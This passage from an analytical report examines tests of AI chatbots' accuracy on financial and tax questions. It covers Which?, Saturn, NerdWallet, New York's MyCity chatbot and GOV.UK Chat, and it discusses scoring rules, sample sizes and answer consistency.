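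These gaps are small. Each criterion is marked out of 20, and the gap is 0.6 of a mark per question for Gemini and two marks for Perplexity. Clarity and accuracy marks also measure different things, so there is no reason to think that 14 marks for clarity represent as much quality as 14 marks for accuracy.

"Clarity and context" also covers more than fluency. AI Overviews came last on it because its answers were often short and lacked extras such as tables, but an answer can read well without a table. The clarity scores of 63% to 71% therefore probably understate how well the answers read. The marker had also just looked for errors, which may have lowered the clarity scores. The table gives some support to the idea that answers are better presented than they are correct, but it would take experiments on readers to show whether anyone was misled.

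### A £25,000 allowance

Which? put a deliberate mistake or garbled wording into one question in each section of its 2025 test. In the money section, that question was "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An individual savings account (ISA) is a British account with tax-free returns, and the most a person could pay in each year was £20,000, not £25,000. Laughlin describes the chatbots' answers in *Can you trust AI?*.

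ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and advised on how to invest the full £25,000, which could have led someone to pay in £5,000 too much and break the tax authority's rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity all corrected the figure, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000. Laughlin gives no result for AI Overviews, perhaps because none appeared.

A false premise of this kind is hard for the user to catch. They supplied the wrong number, so they have no reason to look it up, and an answer that repeats it seems to confirm it. A marker who checks claims one at a time can also miss it, because everything the chatbot says about shares, funds and cash accounts may be true.

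Perplexity, which had the highest overall score in the test, and Meta AI, which had the lowest, gave the two best answers to this question. When the researchers asked how to claim a tax refund, however, Perplexity and ChatGPT linked to companies that charge for the service alongside the free government tool. Meta AI apparently did not make this mistake. Laughlin describes such companies as notorious for high fees, and some have reportedly submitted fraudulent claims. Two failures out of five on one question are too little evidence to estimate a failure rate, and the much larger test by Sathyanathan and colleagues is a better guide.

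### What the companies replied

Google had not seen the searches or the answers from the 2026 test, but objected that 15 queries were "not a representative sample size". As a criticism of the ranking this is right. Suppose a tool's accuracy marks vary from one question to another with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Its average over 15 questions then has a margin of error of about 10 points either way:

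$$1.96 \times \frac{20}{\sqrt{15}} \approx 10$$

That is more than the full gap between Gemini and ChatGPT. Comparisons between the tools are somewhat more reliable than this, because all five got the same questions, but a lead of one or two points isn't meaningful. The objection doesn't apply to individual errors, because an answer giving a capital gains tax rate that lapsed in 2024 would be wrong however many questions the test included.

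OpenAI told Which? that its own testing, with search enabled, gave results that "differed from those described". It did not say how its results differed or whether they were correct. Search can help with rates that change, but ChatGPT seems to have been using it in at least part of the Which? test, since it cited American websites on travel insurance and linked to a discussion on Reddit, where anyone can post, on council tax.

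Microsoft replied that it does not intend Copilot to replace professional advice, and encouraged people to verify its answers. Perplexity did not reply. In the earlier exchange, in 2025, OpenAI recommended its search tool and pointed to a newer model, Google and Microsoft reminded users to check answers, and Meta did not comment.

All three companies that replied in 2026 leave users to check the answers themselves and offer links or reminders, but the links would not always have helped. Besides the Reddit thread, AI Overviews linked to a YouTube video in which an American enthusiast promoted shares and to an Instagram clip about ISAs. Copilot, asked how to sell a home quickly, showed a paid advertisement for a company that buys houses for cash, often below the open-market price.

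Many users may see little need to check the answers they get. The polling company Yonder surveyed 4,189 UK adults for Which? in September 2025, and 51% said they used AI to search the web. Of those, 47% trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, rising to nearly two thirds among frequent users. About a third of respondents (34%) believed that AI draws on authoritative sources, and 17% said they relied on it for financial advice.

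The survey doesn't quite establish what Which? calls a worrying mismatch between trust and quality, because 47% is a share of people and 71% is a share of marks. Someone who trusts a tool "to a reasonable extent" and checks its answers when a lot of money is at stake may have judged its reliability about right. The figure for sources is more worrying, since people who assume the sources are authoritative are unlikely to open them.

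### Saturn's all-pass rule

Saturn is a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers. It serves more than 750 advice firms and 6,500 advisers, according to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026). Evidence that free chatbots give poor advice benefits these advisers, who compete with the chatbots. That is no reason to dismiss the study, but Saturn's own staff ran it and had to make many choices about what an answer must contain.

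They put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each, which makes 10,890 answers. The subjects included debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. One model had been retired, so the headline results cover the other 17:

| Questions | Average of the models | Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, the best model |
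|---|---|---|
| All | 43% | 61% |
| Easy: general financial knowledge, no calculation | 54% | not given |
| Hard: several parts, interacting tax rules, precise figures | 12% | 33% |

At the bottom, some models failed 99% of the hard questions, as Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reports. That headline is misleading, because an incomplete answer need not contain anything inaccurate. Randall gives Saturn's breakdown of the failures, and multiplying each share by 57 shows what happened to a typical 100 answers:

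| Outcome | Share of failures | Per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | – | 43 |
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10 |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21 |
| Stated a rule that does not exist | 6.1% | 3 |
| Used outdated rules | 2.3% | 1 |
| Failed for other reasons | 36.1% | 21 |

(The last column adds up to 99 because of rounding.) More than half of the failures were omissions. If Saturn had failed only the answers that got something wrong, up to 75% might have passed instead of 43%, though probably fewer, since an incomplete answer could also contain a false statement. About one answer in 29 contained an invented rule, the kind of error most people associate with chatbots.

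The effect of an all-pass rule is easiest to see with a small calculation. A question about registering for value added tax might require six elements: the turnover threshold, the period over which turnover counts, the deadline for registering, the date from which the firm must charge the tax, the penalty for being late, and the main exception. Suppose a chatbot includes each of these correctly 90% of the time, and that missing one makes it neither more nor less likely to miss another. The chance that all six are there is

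$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53.$$

A marker who gave credit for each element would score this chatbot at 90%. Under the all-pass rule it gets 53%. The longer the list, the harsher the rule becomes:

| Chance of getting each element right | 1 element | 3 elements | 6 elements | 10 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
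| 99% | 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% |

In practice the elements are not independent, because a model that has found the right page on the tax office's website is likely to get most of them from it, while one that has found the wrong page may get none. A score of 90% with partial credit can correspond to anything from 40% to 90% under the all-pass rule. A chatbot would pass 90% of the time if its mistakes all fell in the same tenth of its answers. It would pass 40% of the time if it never made two mistakes in one answer, because its mistakes on the six elements would then be spread over 60% of its answers.

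The same calculation can be reversed to estimate accuracy per element from Saturn's results. If every question had six independent elements, an average of 43% would mean that the models got each element right about 87% of the time. The 54% on easy questions would correspond to 90% per element, and the 12% on hard ones to 70%. But Saturn's questions surely varied in length, and the hard ones must have needed more elements because they had several parts. With ten elements, 12% corresponds to 81% per element. The number of elements may therefore explain part of the drop on hard questions, but not all of it, because at 90% per element a question would need about 20 elements to bring the pass rate down to 12%.

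Whether the rule is too strict depends on how the reader will use the answer. An answer with five of six elements may be worthless to someone about to withdraw a pension, since the missing one could be the tax charge, but a missing warning hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what an ISA is. The rule treats these cases alike, just as it failed the constructed cloud answer without regard to the harm each error could do. It also gives no credit for brevity, so the surest way to pass is to mention everything, which may make the answer harder for a non-expert to use.

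Saturn's 43% and the accuracy scores of 58% to 67% from Which? are therefore compatible. The models in Saturn's test may even have been better than the ones Which? tested, but the scores don't show whether they were, because the questions also differed.

### Free and paid models

Which? tested only free tools in 2026. Saturn tested free and paid models, and Randall reports that the free ones failed 63% of the time and the paid ones 49%. The people least able to afford an adviser are also the most likely to use a free chatbot, which Saturn raises as a question of fairness in its report.

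Failure rates varied widely among the free models, from 56% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 82% for Claude Haiku 4.5. That 26-point gap is larger than the 14-point gap between the average free model and the average paid one, so someone who can't pay may gain more by switching to a better free model than the average user gains by subscribing. However, Saturn ran Luna at a setting labelled "max", and a free user may get a faster and weaker version.

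*غالبية الاستشارات المالية عبر الذكاء الاصطناعي «خاطئة»* (شبلي, 2026), an Arabic version of a Financial Times report, describes two of Haiku's mistakes. One, about pension tax, could have cost a saver a £17,500 penalty. In the other, Haiku invented a rule that graduates may stop repaying a student loan if they move abroad. Newer models did better than older ones in the same study, so a subscription to an old model may be poor value. Even the best of the paid models failed 39% of the questions, and subscribers do not get the protection that comes with a human adviser. People who lose money by following a chatbot have no right to compensation from the company that made it, though Which? notes that a review for Britain's financial regulator has discussed the idea.

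### Better than what people do anyway?

Saturn compared the chatbots' answers with complete and correct ones. Most people who ask a chatbot about money would otherwise have asked a friend, guessed or done nothing, so an answer that fails Saturn's test could still be better than those alternatives.

MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research by Taha Choukhmane, an assistant professor there. He found that following AI advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to what standard economic models recommend. But the advice did not adjust spending well after a change in income, let investments drift instead of rebalancing them, and had retired people draw down too little of their savings. It was also biased by what the user had typed.

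This result doesn't contradict Saturn's. Advice to save more each month can help someone over forty years even if it omits a threshold, whereas the £17,500 penalty comes from a single transaction. A standard economic model is a debatable benchmark because it makes assumptions about what people want. But the study measures whether users would end up better off, which a pass rate doesn't.

### Tax questions and the small firm

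NerdWallet's test is the closest to a small firm's situation, although its taxpayers were individuals. Self-employed people in the United States generally report business profits on their personal tax returns, so many of the same rules apply.

Three testers each put seven questions to the default versions of ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity, for a total of 63 conversations. Three questions came from an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) practice quiz for people who want to become licensed tax preparers. The other four were open-ended, such as how to prepare to file taxes for the first time. For each of these, the testers played a made-up taxpayer and gave further details only when the chatbot asked. One of these taxpayers was a 19-year-old student in Massachusetts with a summer job in New York, some cryptocurrency and $700 in betting winnings.

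Woock reports that all three chatbots "nearly aced" the quiz questions, which each had a single correct answer. They did less well on the open questions. Some answers gave a standard deduction (the amount most people can subtract from their income before tax) that was wrong by nearly $3,000. Others offered a discontinued tax credit for new electric cars, or said there was no deduction for overtime pay when there was one. Several told the user to file in the wrong state.

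NerdWallet marked omissions less harshly than Saturn did. On its five-point scale for factual correctness, an answer with one notable omission got 4, an answer with several got 3, and false answers got 2 or 1 depending on how much damage they could do. When a first-time filer asked for help, one chatbot left out both the April 15 filing deadline and the penalties for not filing. That answer would probably get a 3 or 4 for correctness on NerdWallet's scale, but Saturn would fail it if the deadline was on the list.

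The scale makes sense for judging harm, but it was only part of the marking, which also rewarded answers that resembled NerdWallet's "house views". That measures agreement with NerdWallet rather than accuracy. The company earns money from advertisers whose products appear on its site, and one question asked for a tax software recommendation. Woock describes the results but gives no average scores, so there is no error rate to compare with Saturn's.

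Some of the mistakes would probably matter more to a firm than to an employee. A firm may have customers or staff in several states, so it is missing more of what it needs when advice focuses on federal tax and neglects state tax. Its owner may also use one chatbot account for both household and business. The testers began every conversation by telling the chatbot to forget earlier ones, but the chatbots still carried over personal details. An owner who asks about a spouse's salary one day and the firm's payroll the next could get an answer that mixes the two.

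Woock thinks the made-up taxpayers would mostly have been fine, because tax software or an accountant would have asked for the facts again and caught the errors. This seems right as long as the chatbot isn't preparing the return. The New York Times had Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok prepare returns for eight fictional taxpayers from training materials. Its article, which appeared in The Star as *A word to the wise* (2026), advised readers not to use the chatbots for this. A tax return has something like an all-pass rule, since one wrong entry can change the amount due.

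Tax software also catches errors only at filing time. Sam Taube, another NerdWallet writer, asked a chatbot how to reduce his taxable income between New Year and the filing deadline. It suggested selling investments at a loss, but Taube knew that only losses from sales before the end of the year count. A self-employed courier who bought an electric car partly for the tax credit would learn from the software only months later that the credit no longer existed.

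## Government chatbots for people running a business

Several of the wrong tax answers came from outdated pages or from websites in another country. A government can avoid part of that problem by building a chatbot that answers only from its own official pages. New York City and the UK government have both built such chatbots and offered them to business owners early on. Both chatbots still gave answers that could cost an owner money or lead to a fine.

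### New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023, New York City added a chatbot for business owners to MyCity, a project to bring the city's online services together. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's cloud, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" (City of New York, 2023). The city listed complying with regulations and avoiding fines among the chatbot's topics, so owners had good reason to ask it what the law allowed.

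Five months later, The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that investigates technology, tested the chatbot with the local newsroom THE CITY. The reporters typed in questions that a landlord, employer or restaurant owner might ask and compared the answers with the law. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, from March 2024, describes these answers, including two that Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC, a legal assistance non-profit, got when she tried the chatbot herself:

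| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| May an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Must a landlord accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or their family lives |
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law of 2020 |
| Are there rules on telling staff about schedule changes? | No | Yes |
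| May a funeral home conceal its prices? | Yes | No, under a federal rule |
| May a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Is there a limit on rent? | No | Yes, for the city's many rent-stabilised homes |

Black, who directs the organisation's housing work across the city, called these basic points of housing policy and said that if the city could not make the chatbot accurate, it should take it down. Quartz, a business news site, pointed out that the city's own website had the right answer about housing vouchers, which help people on low incomes pay their rent. Refusing tenants because they pay with such assistance has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. That page may not have been among the 2,000 that the chatbot used, or the search may have missed it.

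Nobody outside the project knows why the chatbot failed, and Microsoft declined to answer The Markup's questions. The answers on cash and vouchers would have been right in much of the United States, because federal law generally lets businesses refuse cash and landlords refuse vouchers. The model may therefore have used general American rules from its training when the retrieved pages didn't cover a question. That can't explain the answers on tips and funeral prices, which were wrong under federal rules too.

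### Why the test gives no error rate

A single unlawful answer proves that a chatbot can give unlawful advice. To estimate how often it does, a tester also has to count the correct answers and ask questions like those users ask. The Markup did not report how many questions its staff tried, and reporters understandably look for questions where a wrong answer would matter.

The table lists seven wrong answers, but they don't show how often the chatbot is wrong. A news article could report the same seven errors whether the chatbot got 5% of 140 questions wrong or half of 14.

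The city's technology office defended the chatbot, telling The Markup that it had "already provided thousands of people with timely, accurate answers", but the office gave no count of inaccurate answers and did not explain how anyone had checked the answers.

The reporters had stronger evidence on one question. Ten staff members separately asked whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers, and all ten got the wrong answer. If the chatbot had been wrong only half the time, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would have been about 1 in 1,000. Another reporter had once received the correct answer, so the chatbot was not wrong every time, but the error was clearly not a chance occurrence. Andrew Rigie, who heads an association of New York restaurants and bars, told The Markup that a business owner had also found inaccurate answers and alerted him to them.

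### New warnings, then removal

When the reporters first tested the chatbot, a small note on its page warned that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The same page described the chatbot as a source of official business information and advised users to check answers using the links provided, but many answers had no links.

The city kept the chatbot running after the report. In a statement to the technology news site Engadget, a spokesperson called it a clearly marked pilot and pointed to the disclaimers. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems, and his chief adviser compared the chatbot to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that improved with time.

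The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* describes the new warning that visitors should double-check answers and not use them as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city had evidently added the warning to the page without changing the information available to the model.

City staff later improved some answers and apparently limited the questions the chatbot would take. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said while discussing a $12 billion budget gap that cutting the chatbot could save money. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars, though he conceded that saving this amount would not close the gap. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*.

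Mamdani's spokesperson said a member of his transition team got the idea from the newsrooms' reporting. Neither the mayor nor The Markup gave results from a new test. The errors from 2024 were real, but the chatbot's accuracy when it closed is unknown.

### Four stages of GOV.UK Chat

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the government's website, took longer to open its chatbot to the public. It began with a prototype in July 2023, three rounds of internal testing and a trial with a dozen users. These are the larger stages that followed:

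| Stage | Users | Questions | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited trial, late 2023 | 1,000 invited | not given | GPT-3.5 |
| Web pilot for business users, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| First weeks in the app, from 26 March 2026 | more than 7,800 | more than 15,000 | Claude |

Human experts marked a sample of answers from the 2023 trial. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that accuracy was below the standard required for the site, and that a few answers contained made-up information, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

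For the second stage, GDS placed links to the chatbot on selected business pages. During development, specialists at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, scored its answers, according to GDS's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Content designers, who write the site's guidance, also wrote example answers for comparison.

The chatbot did not use HMRC's internal manuals, which set out tax rules in much more detail than the public guidance. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants, warned in *Government tests AI chatbot for tax and other questions* (2024) that this might limit the chatbot's value for businesses with complex queries. The chatbot still did not use the manuals after its launch, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026).

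GDS announced the chatbot's full launch on 14 May 2026 in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). By then the chatbot had been in the GOV.UK app for seven weeks without publicity, and GDS reported that it had performed at the same level as in the app pilot.

### From question to answer

GOV.UK Chat is a RAG system. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and an official record that DSIT, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published in October 2025 explain the steps. Suppose a new sole trader asks how to apply for a UTR, the reference number that HMRC gives to each taxpayer:

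1. Software scans the question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects it if it finds any. A further filter blocks inappropriate questions.
2. The language model sorts the question by intent. A greeting, a request for advice and a factual question each lead to a different kind of response. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify it.
3. The system searches the guidance by meaning. At the time of the record it held about 100,000 pages, split at their headings into roughly 700,000 sections. It then reorders the results to favour current and authoritative types of document.
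4. The model writes an answer from the retrieved sections, with instructions to use nothing else. If they answer only part of the question, it gives a partial answer.
5. A language model checks the draft for advice, unsuitable language and poor quality. If the draft passes, the user sees it with links to the pages behind it.

Splitting pages into sections solved a problem from 2023, when some pages were too long for the model to process. But the chatbot can now miss an exception further down a page, because the search may not return the section containing it. GDS keeps each section's headings attached to it, which helps the search find sections on the right topic, but the exception can still be missed.

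### Six criteria and three kinds of checking

GDS judges each new version by six criteria:

- **Groundedness:** the answer follows the retrieved guidance.
- **Relevance and answer rate:** the answer addresses the question, and the system handles questions outside its scope correctly.
- **Factual accuracy:** every fact agrees with GOV.UK.
- **Factual completeness:** the answer includes all the necessary details.
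- **Reliability:** performance and answers are consistent.
- **Reputational safety:** the system avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content. In the two pilots, all 508 attempts to trick it into such an answer failed.

During development, LLM judges compare the chatbot's answers with a set of "ideal answers", which lets the team test every change quickly. Experts from GDS and other departments read conversations and mark answers by hand. Once the chatbot is in use, automated monitoring flags possible problems for people to review.

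Live monitoring covers questions that neither the experts nor the test-set writers thought of. It probably catches false statements better than omissions, because a monitor that compares an answer only with the retrieved sections cannot detect a condition that the search missed.

GDS relied less on user surveys. In the 2023 trial, nearly 70% of 157 respondents found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, although GDS considered the accuracy too low. In the 45 survey responses GDS analysed from the app pilot, 73% found the answers useful and 64% were satisfied. With so few responses, the 73% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Accuracy had improved considerably by then, but satisfaction had hardly changed.

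### Accuracy of 90%, answer rate of 88%

GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. It credits the work of GDS's data scientists and better language models, but doesn't separate the two effects. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions it was designed to handle.

These two figures belong together, because a chatbot can raise its accuracy by declining the hard questions. The first row of this table combines GDS's figures, assuming that the 90% covers only the in-scope questions that received an answer. The other two rows are made up for comparison:

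| System | Accurate answers per 100 questions | Inaccurate answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 88%, accuracy 90% | 79 | 9 | 12 |
| Answers everything, accuracy 76% | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Answers 50%, accuracy 98% | 49 | 1 | 50 |

The third system has the highest accuracy but helps the fewest people. The first two help almost the same number, but the second gives many more bad answers. GDS did not publish the answer rate for the original 76%, so the size of the real improvement is unclear. The improvement probably didn't come from declining more often, since GDS added clarifying questions because some users of the web pilot had received no answer.

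Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. GDS says that the "inaccurate" answers often addressed only part of the question. Many of the nine inaccurate answers in the first row would therefore be incomplete rather than false.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) assessed its own chatbot, which creates more uncertainty about the results than sampling error does. GDS set the standard and chose the assessors. It has not published the ideal answers or said how much of the marking was done by experts and how much by software. Sampling error is small because GDS reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the app pilot, and a 90% result from a sample of about that size has a margin of error of less than two percentage points.

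GDS also says that its chatbot scores higher on government questions than popular consumer assistants, but it doesn't name them or give their scores. Outsiders could check this claim with CitizenQuery-UK, the set of questions based on the same website. The ODI, a British data institute, has released the code and data for it.

A single accuracy figure for all topics is of limited use to a business owner, because accuracy on one topic can be much lower than the average. If a fifth of the questions were about tax and the chatbot got 75% of those right, it would still average 90% by getting about 94% of the others right. Tax is one of the three subjects that people asked about most after the March release.

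### The missing childcare threshold

One widely reported answer concerned Tax-Free Childcare, a scheme in which the government adds to what parents pay for childcare. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, an essay from an advisory firm, gives the fullest account. Someone with an income of £99,000 asked how a £1,000 increase would affect their eligibility. The chatbot reportedly replied that they would stay eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level.

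The essay credits The Times, but the original source appears to be Dan Neidle, a tax expert and former tax lawyer who tested the chatbot and took his concerns to the newspaper in May 2026. Horton (2026), in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*, links him to the chatbot's reported errors on the childcare threshold and capital gains tax. DSIT disputed his criticism and told National Technology News that the answers were appropriate (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*).

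DSIT has a point about the conclusion, because parents lose eligibility when their expected adjusted net income is *over* £100,000, and £99,000 plus £1,000 is exactly £100,000. But adjusted net income includes more than salary, so one pound of taxable savings interest would take the person over the limit. The answer left out the threshold and didn't ask about other income, so it should have failed GDS's own completeness criterion even if its conclusion was correct.

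Clarifying questions may not prevent this kind of error, because the childcare question was clearly worded and only someone who already knew the rule would notice that a fact was missing. A human adviser would probably have asked about other income. Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context", but GDS's published pilot results include no accuracy figure for helpline staff.

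### Independent tests since the launch

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British body that campaigns for low-income taxpayers, asked the chatbot a series of common tax questions in May 2026. It describes three answers in LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Which? also tried the chatbot on questions its readers often ask. The main results were:

| Tester | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|
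| LITRG | I received £5,000 in bank interest. Do I need to file a tax return? | Correct and comprehensive |
| LITRG | Is capital gains tax due if I give a house to my sister? | Answered no, although tax may be due on the market value |
| LITRG | My pension is £33,000. Must I repay my heating payment? | Answered no without knowing about other income |
| Which? | How can I reduce inheritance tax on my estate? | Declined repeatedly |
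| Which? | How is rental income taxed? | Correct, with important omissions |
| Which? | How do the new digital reporting rules apply? | Detailed, with the thresholds and dates |

LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax seemed lower than 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the government's. It doesn't report an overall score or how many questions it asked, so its test has the same limit as The Markup's. Its conclusion is compatible with GDS's figure, which covers all topics, not just tax.

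The answer about the house is the most worrying because it states a false rule and the tax on a house can be large. The heating answer resembles the childcare one. Pensioners must repay the winter fuel payment if their total taxable income is above £35,000, so someone with a £33,000 pension and £5,000 of profit from a small business would have to repay it. The chatbot did recommend checking total income, but its opening sentence stated that the user owed nothing.

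The refusals on inheritance tax were safer but not very helpful. On the third attempt, the Which? writer got a message that the answer had not met the chatbot's content guidelines. This suggests the system drafted an answer and the final check blocked it, perhaps because it read like advice. The writer then reworded the question and still got no answer.

Since April 2026, landlords and self-employed people with more than £50,000 of relevant income have had to keep digital records and report to HMRC under a scheme called Making Tax Digital. The chatbot didn't mention the scheme when asked how rental income is taxed. It explained the scheme well when asked about it directly, so the guidance was evidently available to it, but a landlord who has never heard of the scheme wouldn't know to ask.

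### An old fee on an official page

Official pages can also be wrong. Di Tunno and Starr, who work on online guidance at the UK Department for Business and Trade, describe a case from the department in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (2026). Someone searched Google for the cost of setting up a charity, and the AI Overview gave a fee of £40 by post or £13 online. Since 1 February 2026, registering a company had cost £124 by post or £100 online.

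The main guidance page had the new fees, but the AI Overview used an old, unmaintained GOV.UK page that mentioned charities. That page probably looked like the closer match for a search about charities. Hardly anyone would have found it before AI search.

The department's correction does not fully answer the search. Registering with the Charity Commission is free, and a charity pays the company fee only if it also registers as a company. A full answer would start with the type of charity.

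The department then found 150 guidance pages that had not been updated in five years, had fewer than 11 views in that time and had no current owner. Staff considered adding a banner to mark them as out of date, but people in user research had skipped such banners, and staff also wanted to keep the pages away from AI systems. They redirected the pages instead, some to the National Archives. A reader asked under the post whether AI systems could still find the archived copies, and the department published no reply.

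The department is testing a plan to review the remaining pages at least every six months and show the date of the next review. It has some early evidence that better pages lead to better answers. Microsoft's Copilot had wrongly answered that a holiday home must have an energy rating of E or higher to be let. After the department published a new page on the subject, Copilot answered more accurately that this depends on several factors. This single before-and-after comparison can't rule out a change in Copilot itself. The department plans to buy software to track AI answers more widely.

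The fee case also matters for GOV.UK Chat, although a different system made the error. GDS told users in 2024 that the chatbot would always use the most up-to-date guidance because it relied on GOV.UK, but the 150 neglected pages were also GOV.UK guidance. GDS's ranking favours current documents, which should reduce the risk. However, those 150 pages are a tiny part of a site with more than 700,000, and an answer based on an old page would still count as grounded.

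### Warnings and links as safeguards

GOV.UK Chat starts by explaining its purpose and how GDS uses people's data, and it tells users to double-check its answers. Every answer links to its sources, unlike many of MyCity's answers. GDS says users appreciated being able to check answers this way, but doesn't report how many opened the links.

*About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the government's guide for users, warns that AI tools can confidently give false information, but also reassures readers that this one uses only GOV.UK guidance and is designed to minimise the risk. Both statements are fair, but people who already trust the government may pay more attention to the reassurance, as some did in the 2023 trial.

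A link is most useful when the answer contains a specific claim the reader can look up, such as a fee or a deadline. It is less useful when the answer leaves something out, because the reader has to go through the whole page without knowing what is missing, and the missing rule may be on another page. If the link led to the neglected page, opening it would also have confirmed the old company fee.

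According to DSIT's record, people in an earlier pilot found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, but only comparable to the site's ordinary search. Someone who uses the chatbot and then reads the linked pages to check its answer may therefore save little or no time over searching for those pages directly. They may still benefit from a plain explanation or from learning which pages matter.

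The user also carries most of the legal risk. Which? explains that people who follow a wrong answer still owe the correct tax and may face a penalty. HMRC can be bound by its own incorrect advice only in narrow circumstances, and one condition is that the taxpayer's reliance on the advice was reasonable. Which? thinks a taxpayer is unlikely to succeed in arguing this, because the chatbot repeatedly tells users to check. LITRG still recommends taking a screenshot of any answer, which would at least give the taxpayer a record.

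## Asking the same question many times

A screenshot records only one reply, and a taxpayer who asks the same chatbot again an hour later may get a different answer. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random from the likely ones, so two replies to the same question can diverge early and reach opposite conclusions. Web search can also return different pages, and the company may have updated the model.

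A chatbot is consistent if it gives materially the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question. Two replies can word a filing deadline differently and still be consistent, as long as the date is the same. A chatbot can also be consistent without being accurate. When ten of The Markup's staff asked New York's chatbot about housing vouchers, it gave all ten the same wrong answer.

### Two chatbots with the same accuracy

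Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy. Chatbot C always gets the same 80 right and the other 20 wrong. Chatbot D has an 80% chance of getting any question right each time someone asks it.

| | Chatbot C | Chatbot D |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on one try | 80% | 80% |
| Questions answered the same way ten times | 100 | 11 |
| Questions with at least one wrong answer in ten tries | 20 | 89 |
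| Accuracy of the majority answer from five tries | 80% | 94% |

A test with one answer per question can't distinguish these chatbots. It measures average accuracy fairly, but it understates how many questions chatbot D can get wrong. A user who asks D five times and takes the majority answer is right much more often than one who asks once, while asking C again doesn't help.

### ChatGPT and 719 business hypotheses

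In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT on 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access articles published since 2021 in nine marketing and management journals. Each hypothesis stated a cause and an effect, and the article reported whether the data supported it. The researchers asked ChatGPT whether each hypothesis was true or false, repeated the identical prompt ten times, and compared every answer with the published result. They ran the test with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

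| | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy across all answers | 76.5% | 80% |
| Hypotheses judged correctly all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses judged wrongly all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Same answer all ten times (sum of the two rows above) | 80.2% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy on unsupported hypotheses | 13.6% | 16.4% |

Washington State University's press release, *AI gets a D*, gives a figure of 73% for the 2025 test, which is the share of hypotheses ChatGPT got right all ten times. This is easy to confuse with the share it answered consistently, which was 87%. Cicek also describes several cases in which ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

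Average accuracy hardly changed from one round of prompts to the next. In 2025 it stayed between 78% and 81% in all ten rounds, even though the answers to about 95 of the hypotheses changed at least once. About 20% of the hypotheses received a wrong answer in a single round, and 27% received at least one wrong answer over ten rounds.

Cicek and colleagues advise managers to ask important questions several times and compare the answers, but their results suggest that this catches only a minority of errors. About 70% of the wrong answers (13.9 of 20 percentage points) were on hypotheses that GPT-5 mini got wrong all ten times, so repeating the question would not have exposed them. When all ten answers agreed, they were right 84% of the time (72.9 out of 86.8), only slightly more often than a single answer (80%). When they disagreed, about 54% were right, which is close to chance. Managers therefore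 have good reason to distrust conflicting answers, but little more reason to trust ten matching answers than a single one.

### Correcting for chance

Someone who tosses a coin on true-or-false questions will get about half of them right. To correct for this, the researchers compared ChatGPT's improvement over a coin with the largest improvement possible:

$$\frac{0.80-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.60$$

A model that could answer 60% of the questions and chose at random on the rest would also score 80%, because it would get half of the remaining 40% right. By the same calculation, the 76.5% from 2024 corresponds to 53% answered without guessing.

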